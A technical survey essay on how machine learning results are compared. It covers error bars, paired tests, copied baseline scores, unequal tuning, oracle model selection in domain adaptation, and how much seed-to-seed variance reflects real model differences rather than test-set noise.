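Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. With the three runs that many Office-31 papers used, the gap has to be about 2.3 standard deviations, and in practice more, because the formula slightly underestimates the required gap for small samples.

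Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image classifiers on three datasets, 50 times each, and found standard deviations ($\sigma$) from 0.13 to 0.69 points. The ViT-Tiny network had a standard deviation of 0.46 points on the CIFAR-100 dataset. If two methods vary this much, a researcher needs about 13 runs of each to detect a gap of 0.5 points, and about 83 runs of each to detect a gap of 0.2 points.

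An average over tasks needs fewer runs per task. If the run-to-run noise is independent across six transfer pairs, averaging cuts its variance to one-sixth, and three runs per pair are roughly enough to detect a gap of $\sigma$ in the average column. This calculation applies only to those six pairs and those test images, so it can't show whether the method would also win on other tasks.

### Using training logs to save runs

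Huang tested whether the training logs researchers already have could replace some of these runs. These logs record measurements such as the error on held-out validation data after each pass. If runs that look good early tend to finish well, part of the variation in final scores is predictable, and subtracting that part should narrow the confidence interval. Online businesses use a similar adjustment when they test changes to a website.

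The method fits the adjustment separately for each model, because a difference in early error between two models may be part of the real difference between them. It changes only the interval around the measured gap. Huang's main version used the validation error one-third of the way through training, a choice fixed in advance.

The adjusted intervals were 1.9% to 8.8% narrower in eight of nine comparisons with 50 runs per model. With ten runs, they were wider in all nine because estimating the adjustment added more noise than it removed. Searching the logs for the most predictive measurement usually made the intervals worse, even with 50 runs.

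The technique therefore fails when researchers most need it. It was also hardly needed for the nine comparisons, since the gaps between the models were 1.0 to 12.3 points. Given the standard deviations Huang reports, ten unadjusted runs would have been enough to separate every pair.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Researchers can't retrain a commercial language model that they reach only through a company's interface. Bouthillier and colleagues exclude this case from their framework because the only variation left to study is in the test data. Miller (2024), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, addresses it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error then describes how much the score might change with a different sample.

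For a test with $n$ independent right-or-wrong questions and a score of $\bar{s}$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. A simple comparison of models A and B combines their separate errors as $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead. The variance of the difference is

$$SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so $r$ is usually positive and the error shrinks. If the models have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. (Miller's own worked example gives a reduction of one third, which doesn't match the formula.)

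In an invented example, two trained networks classify the 795 images in Office-31's Webcam domain. Network A makes 64 errors and network B makes 80, a gap of 2.0 points in A's favour. A reader who knows only the two accuracies would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points for the gap and a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.8. Suppose both networks are wrong on the same 54 images, which therefore don't affect the gap. B alone is wrong on 26 images and A alone on 10, and the standard error calculated from these disagreements is 0.75 points. The interval narrows to +0.5 to +3.5, which supports the claim that A is more accurate on images of this kind.

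Pairing takes no extra computation, but it requires both models' answers to every question. Researchers who copy a row from an earlier paper have only the average, so they can't do it. The result also applies only to the two trained networks that were tested. Another seed could produce a worse version of A, and the researcher has to retrain to rule that out. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing the training runs as well, by giving both methods the same data splits and seeds in each repeat.

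Later work extends Miller's approach. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) generalizes the paired test from two models to many. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang separated noise in the choice of questions from noise in the models' answers in 2025 and found that a paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

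### What authors report

Demšar counted the use of these methods in 174 relevant papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003. The share that reported deviations or confidence intervals ranged from 19% to 48% a year and was lowest in 2003. Each year, between a quarter and about half of the papers used some procedure to compare methods overall, though some only counted wins. Miller gives a less precise but similar description of language model evaluation in 2024, where the practice is to put the highest number in bold but not necessarily to test it.

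NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for paper submissions in 2021. In the current version, authors answer whether their paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other suitable information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, they should state which source of variation the error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Following these guidelines would avoid the confusion over ± in the Office-31 tables.

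The NeurIPS guidelines for 2022 let authors answer "no" on the checklist if they give a proper justification, such as that error bars "would be too computationally expensive". In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist, which leaves much to each reviewer's discretion.

Three papers from 2026 show the range of answers. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) answered "No". It introduced a harder benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, and reported single success rates without error bars because more runs through commercial interfaces would have cost too much.

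Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, also answered "No", although they had trained with three seeds. Their justification mentions both averages over the seeds and each method's best result. A best result is a poor substitute for an error bar. With normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which favors methods with more variable runs.

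*TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models of tabular data and reported means and standard deviations over five seeds for the supervised results. It also used Friedman tests and Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, as Demšar had recommended twenty years earlier.

### Cost, few runs and misuse

Researchers usually leave out error bars because of cost, but only error bars for variation between runs require more runs. The Wilcoxon test uses only the scores already in the table, and an error bar for the choice of test questions uses only the answers already collected. Keren and colleagues' benchmark has 50 tasks in one domain and 114 in each of the other two. For a success rate near one half, with one attempt per task, the standard error is about 7 points in the small domain and 5 in the others. One agent, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 82% and 94% on the old benchmark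 and between 28% and 61% on the new one, a drop too large for this noise to explain. A five-point gap between two agents in the small domain, however, could easily be noise. Keren and colleagues could have reported both points without paying for another run.

Another objection is that three or five runs are too few for a useful interval. If two methods each have three runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for their difference extends about 1.1 points either way, which is more than many published leads. But even an interval this wide is useful, because without it readers would see a lead of a few tenths and not how uncertain it is.

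Jordan and colleagues' finding that reliable intervals can take 100 seeds came from reinforcement learning, where results are often erratic. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution fitted the variation in their five supervised tasks well, so intervals from small samples are probably more reliable there. Huang's intervals from ten runs contained the 50-run average at least 95% of the time, though this check somewhat overstates their reliability because the ten runs were among the 50.

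Misuse is a more serious problem. Ben Recht, who led the ImageNet re-test, objected in 2025 to what he called "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist. He thought the original question about error bars was a reasonable check on whether a result is stable, but criticized the later additions about statistical significance. A required test can give false confidence if authors choose the wrong one. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one, because questions about the same passage aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

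Demšar describes a subtler mistake, in which authors test each dataset separately and count only the significant wins. Suppose method A beats method B on all of a thousand datasets, each time by a margin too small to be significant. This count gives A no wins, even though a thousand wins in a row are very unlikely to be due to chance. The test should match the claim. An author who claims that a method is better across tasks should test the whole set of differences, and one who claims a gain on one task, such as A→W, needs repeated runs on that task.

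## The case for re-running every method under one protocol

A third group of researchers thinks that error bars can't rescue a table whose rows come from different experiments. Suppose one team measures method A and another team measures method B. The gap between their average scores has three parts:

$$\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(b_A-b_B)+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the accuracy a method would reach under a common protocol, and $b$ is how much a team's own data preparation, tuning and scoring raise or lower that accuracy. More runs reduce the noise but do not change $b_A-b_B$, so they can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. The two ResNet-50 source-only rows in Office-31 papers, which average 76.1 and 80.35, show how large this difference can be.

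On this view, one team should run every method on the same data, with the same backbone, equal tuning effort and a stated rule for choosing the final model.

### Copied scores in machine translation

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, measured how common score copying is in another field, machine translation. They annotated 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020 that each compared at least two translation systems. For each paper they recorded the scoring methods, any significance test and any scores copied from earlier work. When a paper included copied scores, they also checked whether all the systems had used exactly the same data.

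Comparisons with copied scores were rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 made them. Significance testing peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and declined sharply after 2016. The usual significance tests can't be run on copied scores because they need the translations themselves.

Almost all the papers (98.8%) used BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU depends on how researchers prepare the text. Marie and colleagues rescored the output of two systems from a 2020 competition after common processing steps, such as converting everything to lower case or splitting words from punctuation differently. The Japanese-to-English score rose from 25.5 to as much as 27.8, and the Chinese-to-English score from 36.6 to as much as 39.5. They say most papers would treat a lead of 1.1 points as significant evidence for a better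 system.

Small differences in training data can matter even more. The team trained English-to-German systems on the same collection of sentences and varied only the maximum sentence length. Lowering the limit from 120 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6. Authors rarely report this limit, so a reader could easily credit its effect to a new algorithm.

Marie and colleagues found that 38.5% of papers from 2019 and 2020 compared systems trained or tested on different data. Thirty-eight papers, or 17.4% of the total, had this mismatch and also relied on BLEU alone, copied at least some scores, and used neither a significance test nor the standard scoring tool. Their guideline allows copied scores only if a standard tool produced all of them and the paper gives enough information to reproduce them. A standard tool makes the scoring comparable, but it can't correct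 for differences in training data.

### Unequal tuning

Authors who re-run the baselines themselves can still favour their own method by tuning it harder. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each is normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five settings is then on average 1.16 points above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 points above. An author who tries 100 settings for the new method and five for the baseline will on average find a lead of about 1.3 points. Repeating the winning settings with new seeds won't remove that lead, because the new method really is better tuned.

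*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews a family of methods that create artificial examples of rare categories. Of 69 studies that propose such a method, 68 report it as the best overall, although 41 of these state an exception. A method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. The only study that found no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance.

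Unequal tuning would give newer methods a lead in their authors' comparisons, but so would steady progress, or journals that reject negative results. Those comparisons can't separate the three explanations. An independent re-run can at least test whether the newer methods keep their lead when someone else tunes them.

### DomainBed and the strength of plain training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports such a test in domain generalization, a field close to domain adaptation. A method is trained on labelled data from several domains and then tested on a new domain that supplied no training data, labelled or unlabelled. On Office-Home, for example, a network might be trained on Art, Clipart and Product images and then tested on Real-World ones.

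Their software, DomainBed, covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets. One algorithm was plain training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error with no special step for new domains. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Each repeat included the search for settings, so their error bars also cover luck in that search.

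They used three rules to choose among the 20 settings. The first takes the network with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out selection trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, and repeats this for each of them. Oracle selection uses labelled images from the test domain, which the method isn't supposed to have. These are the averages over the seven datasets:

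| Selection rule | Plain training | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No algorithm beat the average of plain training by more than one point under any rule, but changing the rule changed that average by up to 5.1 points. Most of that change came from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain.

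Colored MNIST comes from the paper that introduced IRM (invariant risk minimization), a method designed to ignore links of this kind. When models were selected using labeled images from the test domain (oracle selection), IRM scored 70.2 on Colored MNIST and plain training scored 58.5. When they were selected using held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8 and plain training 52.0. IRM's large advantage therefore depended on having labels from the test domain.

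Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method with no rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also ask researchers to label oracle results and to limit access to the test domain. In their own oracle experiments, they checked each algorithm against the test-domain labels only 20 times, once per combination of settings, and didn't use those labels to decide when to stop training.

The researchers also report that plain training beat the best published results on four datasets, including Office-Home (67.5 to 65.5). This is weaker evidence because it again compares new runs with copied scores. DomainBed used ResNet-50, where much of the earlier work used the smaller ResNet-18, and it altered the training images more heavily. The researchers acknowledge that the result "does not refute prior work", since other methods might gain from the same changes. The comparison among the nine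 algorithms doesn't have this problem, though an average can hide real gains on single datasets. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, beat plain training by 1.5 points on Office-Home when the team selected models using data from the training domains.

### How authors chose their settings

A year later, Musgrave and colleagues examined domain adaptation. Before re-running any methods, they surveyed 49 papers published at seven leading conferences between 2015 and 2021.

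They first measured how far the best method in each paper's table led DANN on each transfer pair, then averaged these leads by year. On the Office-31 pair with the largest average lead, the lead grew from 2.2 points in 2016 to 15.7 in 2021. On the equivalent Office-Home pair, it grew from 4.0 in 2017 to 20.3 in 2021. Few authors re-implemented DANN, so these figures mostly compare new methods with old DANN runs.

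They then looked at how authors had chosen settings and checkpoints, which are saved states of a network during training. Of the 49 papers, 35 had official code. In 30 of those repositories, the code measured accuracy on all the labelled target data, which is full oracle selection. Another three used target labels in part. Only 11 of the 35 papers named a selection method, and the code matched the text in only two of those. Six papers reported using one of three methods that need no target labels, but the code for five of them used oracle selection.

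None of the papers described itself as using full oracle selection, so a reader would assume that the scores were achievable without target labels, as the task definition requires.

### The re-run over 19 transfer pairs

Musgrave and colleagues implemented all their methods in one code library and tested them on 19 transfer pairs: the six of Office-31, the twelve of Office-Home, and one from handwritten digits (MNIST) to the same digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M). Every training run started from the source-only network for its pair.

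For each method and pair, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then trained four more networks with the best combination. They did this twice, aligning features from a different layer of the network each time. Every method had oracle selection, so the comparison shows how well the methods can perform when their settings are chosen using the true labels.

| Largest lead of the best method on any pair | Reported in 2021 papers | Re-run |
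|---|---|---|
| Office-31, over source-only | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Office-31, over DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Office-Home, over source-only | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| Office-Home, over DANN | 20.3 | 7.9 |

The last row understates the change because its two figures come from different pairs. The reported lead of 20.3 points is for Product→Art, and the 7.9 is for Clipart→Product. On Product→Art, the best method in the re-run leads DANN by 3.5 points.

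On Office-Home, seven of the 29 methods and variants scored below the source-only baseline, which uses no adaptation and averaged 62.6. Simple older methods such as IM did better than many complicated newer ones.

The re-run still shows some progress. MCC, published in 2020, averages 69.8 on Office-Home, compared with 65.7 for DANN, and scores higher on all twelve pairs. The gain is much smaller than the published leads suggested.

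The ranking also depended heavily on the dataset. MCC had the best average on Office-Home but reached only 63.1 on the digits, where the source-only baseline scored 57.7. A method called STAR scored 95.0 on the digits but had the lowest average on Office-Home, at 56.2.

### Choosing a model without target labels

Without target labels, a user needs a substitute score to choose settings. Musgrave and colleagues tested three such scores on 11 of the 19 pairs:

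- IM uses the same formula as the training method of that name, applied to the whole target dataset.
- DEV (deep embedded validation) estimates the error from labelled source images and gives more weight to those that resemble target images.
- SND (soft neighborhood density) measures how tightly target images cluster in the network's features.

SND tended to fall as accuracy rose, so the team also tried it with the sign reversed. They recorded the scores throughout training, which gave 1.36 million measurements. They then looked up which network each score would have picked from all methods, settings and checkpoints. Before doing so, they discarded any network whose accuracy on the source domain was below 98% of the source-only baseline's. Averaged over the six Office-31 pairs, the results were:

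| Score used for selection | Accuracy of the chosen network | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 77.8 | 89.8 | 11.9 |
| DEV | 74.8 | 89.6 | 14.8 |
| SND, reversed | 72.0 | 89.7 | 17.7 |
| SND | 3.2 | 89.7 | 86.5 |

Choosing settings without labels lowered results by about 12 points, even with the best of these scores. The best method in the re-run leads DANN by 2.0 points on the Office-31 average and by 5.6 on its most favourable pair. A user would therefore have more to gain from a better way of choosing settings than from a better adaptation method.

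The losses are this large because a network can score highly and still be inaccurate. IM gives a high score to a network that assigns target images to the wrong categories, as long as it does so confidently and uses many categories. SND gives a very high score to a network that maps all target images to a single point, which can do no better than guess. SND's 3.2% is the accuracy of guessing among the 31 categories of Office-31. Picking the maximum score makes this worse. The team had 64,000 IM measurements on A→W alone, so even a rare failure with a high score was likely to be picked. The best available accuracy is also the maximum of a very large number of measurements, which exaggerates the loss somewhat.

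Selection is easier if the user has already chosen a method, but the loss then depends on the method. With IM as the score, the method RTN loses 2.6 points on average and GVB loses 9.9. Under oracle selection, GVB is ahead of RTN by about a point on both Office datasets. A user who had to select with IM would probably get better results from RTN, so an oracle table can rank two methods in the wrong order for practical use.

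Later work suggests that better selection scores can reduce this loss. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, trained CDAN with seven settings on each Office-Home pair. Selecting with DEV lost 4.07 points, and selecting with SND lost 11.4. Their own metric combines source accuracy, variety of predictions, and whether the prediction for a target image stays the same after small changes to the image. They give its average loss as 0.67 points, although the twelve values they print average 0.27. Either figure is smaller than most differences between methods, but the result comes from the researchers who proposed the metric and involves a choice among only seven networks.

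Chen and colleagues also found that a selection score can penalise one method far more than another. Selecting with a score close to IM lowered CDAN's accuracy by 4.4 points and MCC's by 14.4. MCC's training already pushes predictions towards confidence, so a score that rewards confidence keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall. Adding source accuracy to the score reduced the losses to 0.3 and 0.5 points. A team that applied the original score to every method for fairness would have put MCC at a large disadvantage. This supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's proposal that each method should come with its own selection rule.

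### Testing on the target images used in training

A network that has adapted to particular target images may do less well on new ones from the same domain. Because Musgrave and colleagues, unlike most authors, held some target images back, they could measure the difference. They averaged over the methods that beat source-only:

| Per-image accuracy | Target images used in training | Held-out target images |
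|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| Office-Home | 67.9 | 67.5 |

Testing on held-out pictures lowers the score by 1.3 points on Office-31 and 0.4 on Office-Home. All rows of a table shift in the same direction, so the drop matters most to a reader comparing tables that were tested differently. Someone who wants labels for a fixed collection of pictures can reasonably test on that collection, but someone who will keep receiving new pictures needs the held-out figure.

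Holding images back has a drawback on small datasets. It leaves only 398 DSLR images for training and 100 for testing, so each test image accounts for one percentage point of per-image accuracy.

### Whether a shared protocol is fair

A re-run replaces many authors' choices with those of one team, and that team can also get things wrong. In the re-run by Musgrave and colleagues, SymNets scores 56.1 on Art→Product, 13 points below source-only. The table doesn't show whether SymNets is a poor method for that pair or the re-implementation missed something its inventors knew. Re-implementers also depend on accurate published descriptions, and the team notes that the paper on one method, ATDOC, contained a typo at the time of their experiments.

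Shared settings may also keep some methods from performing at their best, as Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge. They used the same optimiser (the procedure that updates the network's weights), learning-rate schedule and batch size for every method, and a single learning rate for all parts of each model, including the domain classifier in adversarial methods such as DANN.

Giving every method the same number of trials still favours simple methods, because a hundred random trials cover two settings more thoroughly than four. When the team combined another method with DANN, as in MCC-DANN, they kept DANN's settings fixed at the best values from an earlier search, so the combinations started with an advantage. Results also depended on which layer DANN aligned. A variant that aligns the network's final outputs averages 67.2 on Office-Home, 1.5 points more than the standard version in the same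 table. With that variant as the baseline, the largest lead on any Office-Home pair falls from 7.9 to 5.3 points.

The smaller training sets reduce every method's scores, but not necessarily by the same amount. A method that needs many target images to estimate their distribution could lose more from the 20% cut than one that treats each image separately. The re-run also used a single backbone for the Office datasets, so its ranking may not hold for other backbones.

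These problems could explain part of the shrinkage, but they are less likely to explain all of it, because DANN was trained with the same optimiser and the same smaller training sets as the other methods. The re-run is stronger evidence that published leads were inflated than that any particular method is bad.

Re-running a method can give better results than its paper reported. *SURE-EVAL* (2026) re-scored three text-to-speech systems under one protocol. On Chinese speech, the error rates changed by at most 0.10 percentage points. On English speech, all three systems had error rates 0.23 to 0.52 points lower than their papers had reported. Several things differed at once, including the generation settings and the speech recogniser used for scoring, so it isn't possible to tell which of them caused the improvement.

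### A re-comparison of agent training methods in 2026

The same dispute has arisen over the training of language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A common baseline is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts a task several times and training favours the attempts that earned more reward than the others. Self-distillation adds more detailed feedback from a copy of the model that receives extra information during training, such as hints about useful skills. The copy's predictions help to train the version without the hints.

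Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents?*, counted 47 papers on distillation for agents that appeared within 90 days. They found that most comparisons of self-distillation methods reused baseline scores from earlier papers, so differences in training conditions could be mistaken for progress. Of the ten methods they chose to compare, only one came from a paper that had repeated its evaluations.

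The researchers trained all ten methods and GRPO on four benchmarks: household tasks, science experiments, question answering with search, and online shopping. They used three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, which made 12 combinations of model size and benchmark, and 132 training runs of 100 steps each. They evaluated every trained model eight times.

GRPO averaged 49.68 over the 12 combinations. Only two of the ten methods had a higher average, PCSD with 54.26 and AgentOPSD with 51.34. No method beat GRPO in every combination, and PCSD had the best average without coming first in any of them.

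However, Zhong and colleagues trained each method only once per combination of tasks and model. Their ± values measure variation between evaluations of one trained model, not between training runs. The two apparent winners, PCSD and AgentOPSD, get most of their average lead over GRPO from the household tasks with the smallest model, where GRPO scored 28.48, PCSD 72.32 and AgentOPSD 47.50. Without that combination, PCSD's lead falls from 4.58 points to 1.0, and AgentOPSD's from 1.66 to less than 0.1. One run is not enough to tell whether GRPO is weak there or was unlucky.

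Some of the training curves suggest that luck could play a large part in the final scores. With the middle-sized model on the household tasks, AgentOPSD reached 60.0% success at step 35, scored 4.3% or less from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79.3%. If the protocol had ended training at step 60, AgentOPSD's final score would have been 4.3% or less.

The stopping rule also affects the comparison systematically, because most self-distillation methods take longer per step than GRPO. After 100 steps, AgentOPSD averaged 68.1% on the household tasks and GRPO 58.1%. When the team allowed AgentOPSD only as much training time as GRPO had used, its average fell to 37.6%. It is reasonable to match either steps or training time, but the choice changes which of the two methods scores higher.

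The methods may not have been tuned equally well either. The researchers took each method's settings mainly from its paper and code, and kept the method-specific ones the same for all three model sizes. Several shared settings came from the paper that introduced SDAR, one of the ten methods. SDAR doesn't seem to have benefited, since it averaged 46.33, but other methods might do better with settings chosen for them. The study gives good reason to doubt that self-distillation reliably improves on GRPO, but much weaker grounds for ranking the ten methods.

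### Cost and shared code

The 132 training runs took 12,124 hours of computing on H800 chips, including checks during training. Repeating every run twice more would have tripled that. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more methods, more tuning and more repeats, and teams re-running large models tend to give up the repeats.

Shared code can spread the work of re-running methods across researchers. With DomainBed, they can add an algorithm in a few lines and run all the experiments with a single command, so they don't need to copy old rows or rebuild the baselines. Jiang and colleagues released a similar library for transfer learning, TLlib, in 2022. It came from the Tsinghua group whose published scores so many Office-31 papers had copied. Such a library can standardise the data, the backbone and the scoring, but authors who use it still decide how hard to tune their own method.

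## Do differences between seeds reflect real differences between models?

Two runs of a method may score differently because one trained network is better, or because one was luckier with these particular test images. The first kind of variation, called model variance, is variation between runs in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole population from which the test images came. The second, called test-set noise, arises because the test set is a finite sample. A ± value in a results table includes both.

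If some seeds produce better models, a single run may misrepresent a method, and an author can get a better model by training with several seeds and keeping the best run. If the scores differ only because of test-set noise, keeping the best run raises the reported score without improving the model.

### How far a seed can move a score

Picard trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at about 30 seconds per run. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Another 500 runs trained for twice as long and averaged 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. In these longer runs, accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs (passes through the training data), but the spread between seeds didn't narrow afterwards, so even longer training probably wouldn't remove it.

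Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, 50 times each. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs of each network were 0.37 to 0.46 points apart. Picard thinks these figures understate the variation, because all runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights and only the last layer started at random.

The CIFAR-10 range is wide partly because it comes from so many runs. The short runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. On average, 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation span about 1.8 points, which matches the range Picard found. Two runs picked at random are usually much closer together. With the longer training, they would differ by more than half a point about 8% of the time.

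Picard concludes that some seeds are "intrinsically better" than others, and that researchers may be searching for lucky seeds without meaning to. This could happen because the major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, authors try many small changes before submitting, and reviewers favour high scores. But Picard scored every CIFAR-10 network on the same images, so the experiment can't show whether the best seeds would also do well on other images.

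### Lucky seeds on a second set of images

Keller Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether differences between seeds reflect real differences between models. (This is not the Jordan who led the 2024 reinforcement learning study.) Jordan's experiments included training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 epochs, mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The most and least accurate of these runs were 1.4 points apart.

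Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every network on both. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

After 64 epochs of training, differences between seeds hardly reflected real differences between models. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half. Given the spread of scores on 5,000 images, the same runs must have been roughly 0.27 points above average on the half used to pick them. The single best network on the first half scored no better than average on the second.

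After only four epochs, however, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some of these networks really were better. Jordan's conclusion about seeds therefore applies only to networks that have finished training.

### Separating model variance from test-set noise

Jordan explains the missing advantage by looking at single images. Some test images are easy and nearly every network classifies them correctly. On others, the outcome changes from run to run. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon_i$ of all runs misclassify image $i$. If an error on one image makes errors on other images neither more nor less likely, the test score behaves like the average of $n$ separate biased coin flips. Its variance is then

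$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

In an example Jordan gives, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points.

For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences between networks. A better network makes fewer errors across the whole test set, so errors on different images are correlated, which spreads the scores more than independent errors would.

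Jordan proves that this excess gives an unbiased estimate of model variance:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{model}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right].$$

Subtracting the variance due to test-set noise from the observed variance gives $0.149^2-0.145^2 \approx 0.0012$, so the estimated true standard deviation is about 0.034 points. Jordan reports 0.033 from the unrounded data. About 95% of the variance in test scores was therefore test-set noise. The result was similar for a thousand ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, where the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points and the estimated true one was 0.034.

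### Predicting the noise from the error rate

For a task with two classes, Jordan also derives the size of the noise from the error rate alone. The derivation relies on class-wise calibration, which earlier researchers found to hold approximately for networks trained with different seeds. Class-wise calibration means that if 30% of the networks label each image in a group "cat", about 30% of the images in that group are cats.

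Take the images that a share $q$ of the runs label as positive. By calibration, a share $q$ of these images really are positive. The runs that answer "negative" are wrong about those, and the runs that answer "positive" are wrong about the rest, so the error rate on the group is $q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$. Each image contributes a variance of $q(1-q)$, which is half the error rate. Averaging over $n$ test images gives

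$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error})\approx\frac{\text{error}}{2n},$$

provided that model variance is small enough to ignore. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1/20{,}000}$, or 0.22 points. With 500 images, about the size of Office-31's DSLR domain, it is 1.0 point. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by dividing the CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks.

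With $k$ classes, Jordan proves only that the variance is at least error$/(nk)$. The same algebra shows that the variance from test-set noise is at most error$/(2n)$. For the 64-epoch networks, these limits correspond to standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.17 points, and the noise of 0.145 points is near the upper limit. For a 31-class test with 500 images and 10% error, the limits are 0.25 and 1.0 points.

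The formula also helps to explain Picard's results. With an error rate of 9.3% on 10,000 images, test-set noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.22 points, and the standard deviation across Picard's longer runs was 0.20. If those networks were calibrated like Jordan's, this spread could have arisen without any seed being intrinsically better.

### Why equally good networks still get different scores

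Jordan found that a single standard CIFAR-10 training run typically produces a network whose true accuracy is within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the method's average. Jordan says that practitioners in this situation can confidently train each configuration only once.

But the scores of single runs vary much more than the quality of the networks. If two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 0.149 points, the gap between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times0.149$, or 0.21 points. One method would lead by more than 0.2 points about a third of the time. Critics of single runs are therefore right to distrust small leads, even when seeds hardly affect the models' quality.

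Averaging several runs makes the comparison more precise because different networks fail on different borderline images. But it can't remove the effect of which images happened to be drawn for the test set. For the 64-epoch networks, that effect has a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, calculated from the error rate and the noise between runs. Testing both methods on the same images cancels part of this effect.

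Picard's warning about a hidden search for lucky seeds also still applies, though in a different form. If a paper is published because of a favourable seed, its score is too high, and Jordan's split test suggests that the advantage would nearly vanish on new images. The stable ranking in Recht and colleagues' re-test doesn't contradict this, because most of those models differed by far more than seed noise.

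### Training that sometimes fails

Jordan found two exceptions, and one of them is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. The table compares the results with Jordan's image classifiers:

| Training | Standard deviation of test scores | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
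|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |

BERT-Base's scores vary more between seeds than those of the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, but much of that variation is noise from a test set of only 1,725 examples. The 15% of seeds that scored best on validation data beat the average on test data by only 0.09 points. With BERT-Large, most of the variation reflects real differences between models, and retraining it several times and picking the run that scores best on validation data can produce a better model.

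The spread of test scores can therefore be a poor guide to how unstable a method is. When Jordan doubled the learning rate for CIFAR-10 training, the standard deviation of the scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated model variance rose fivefold.

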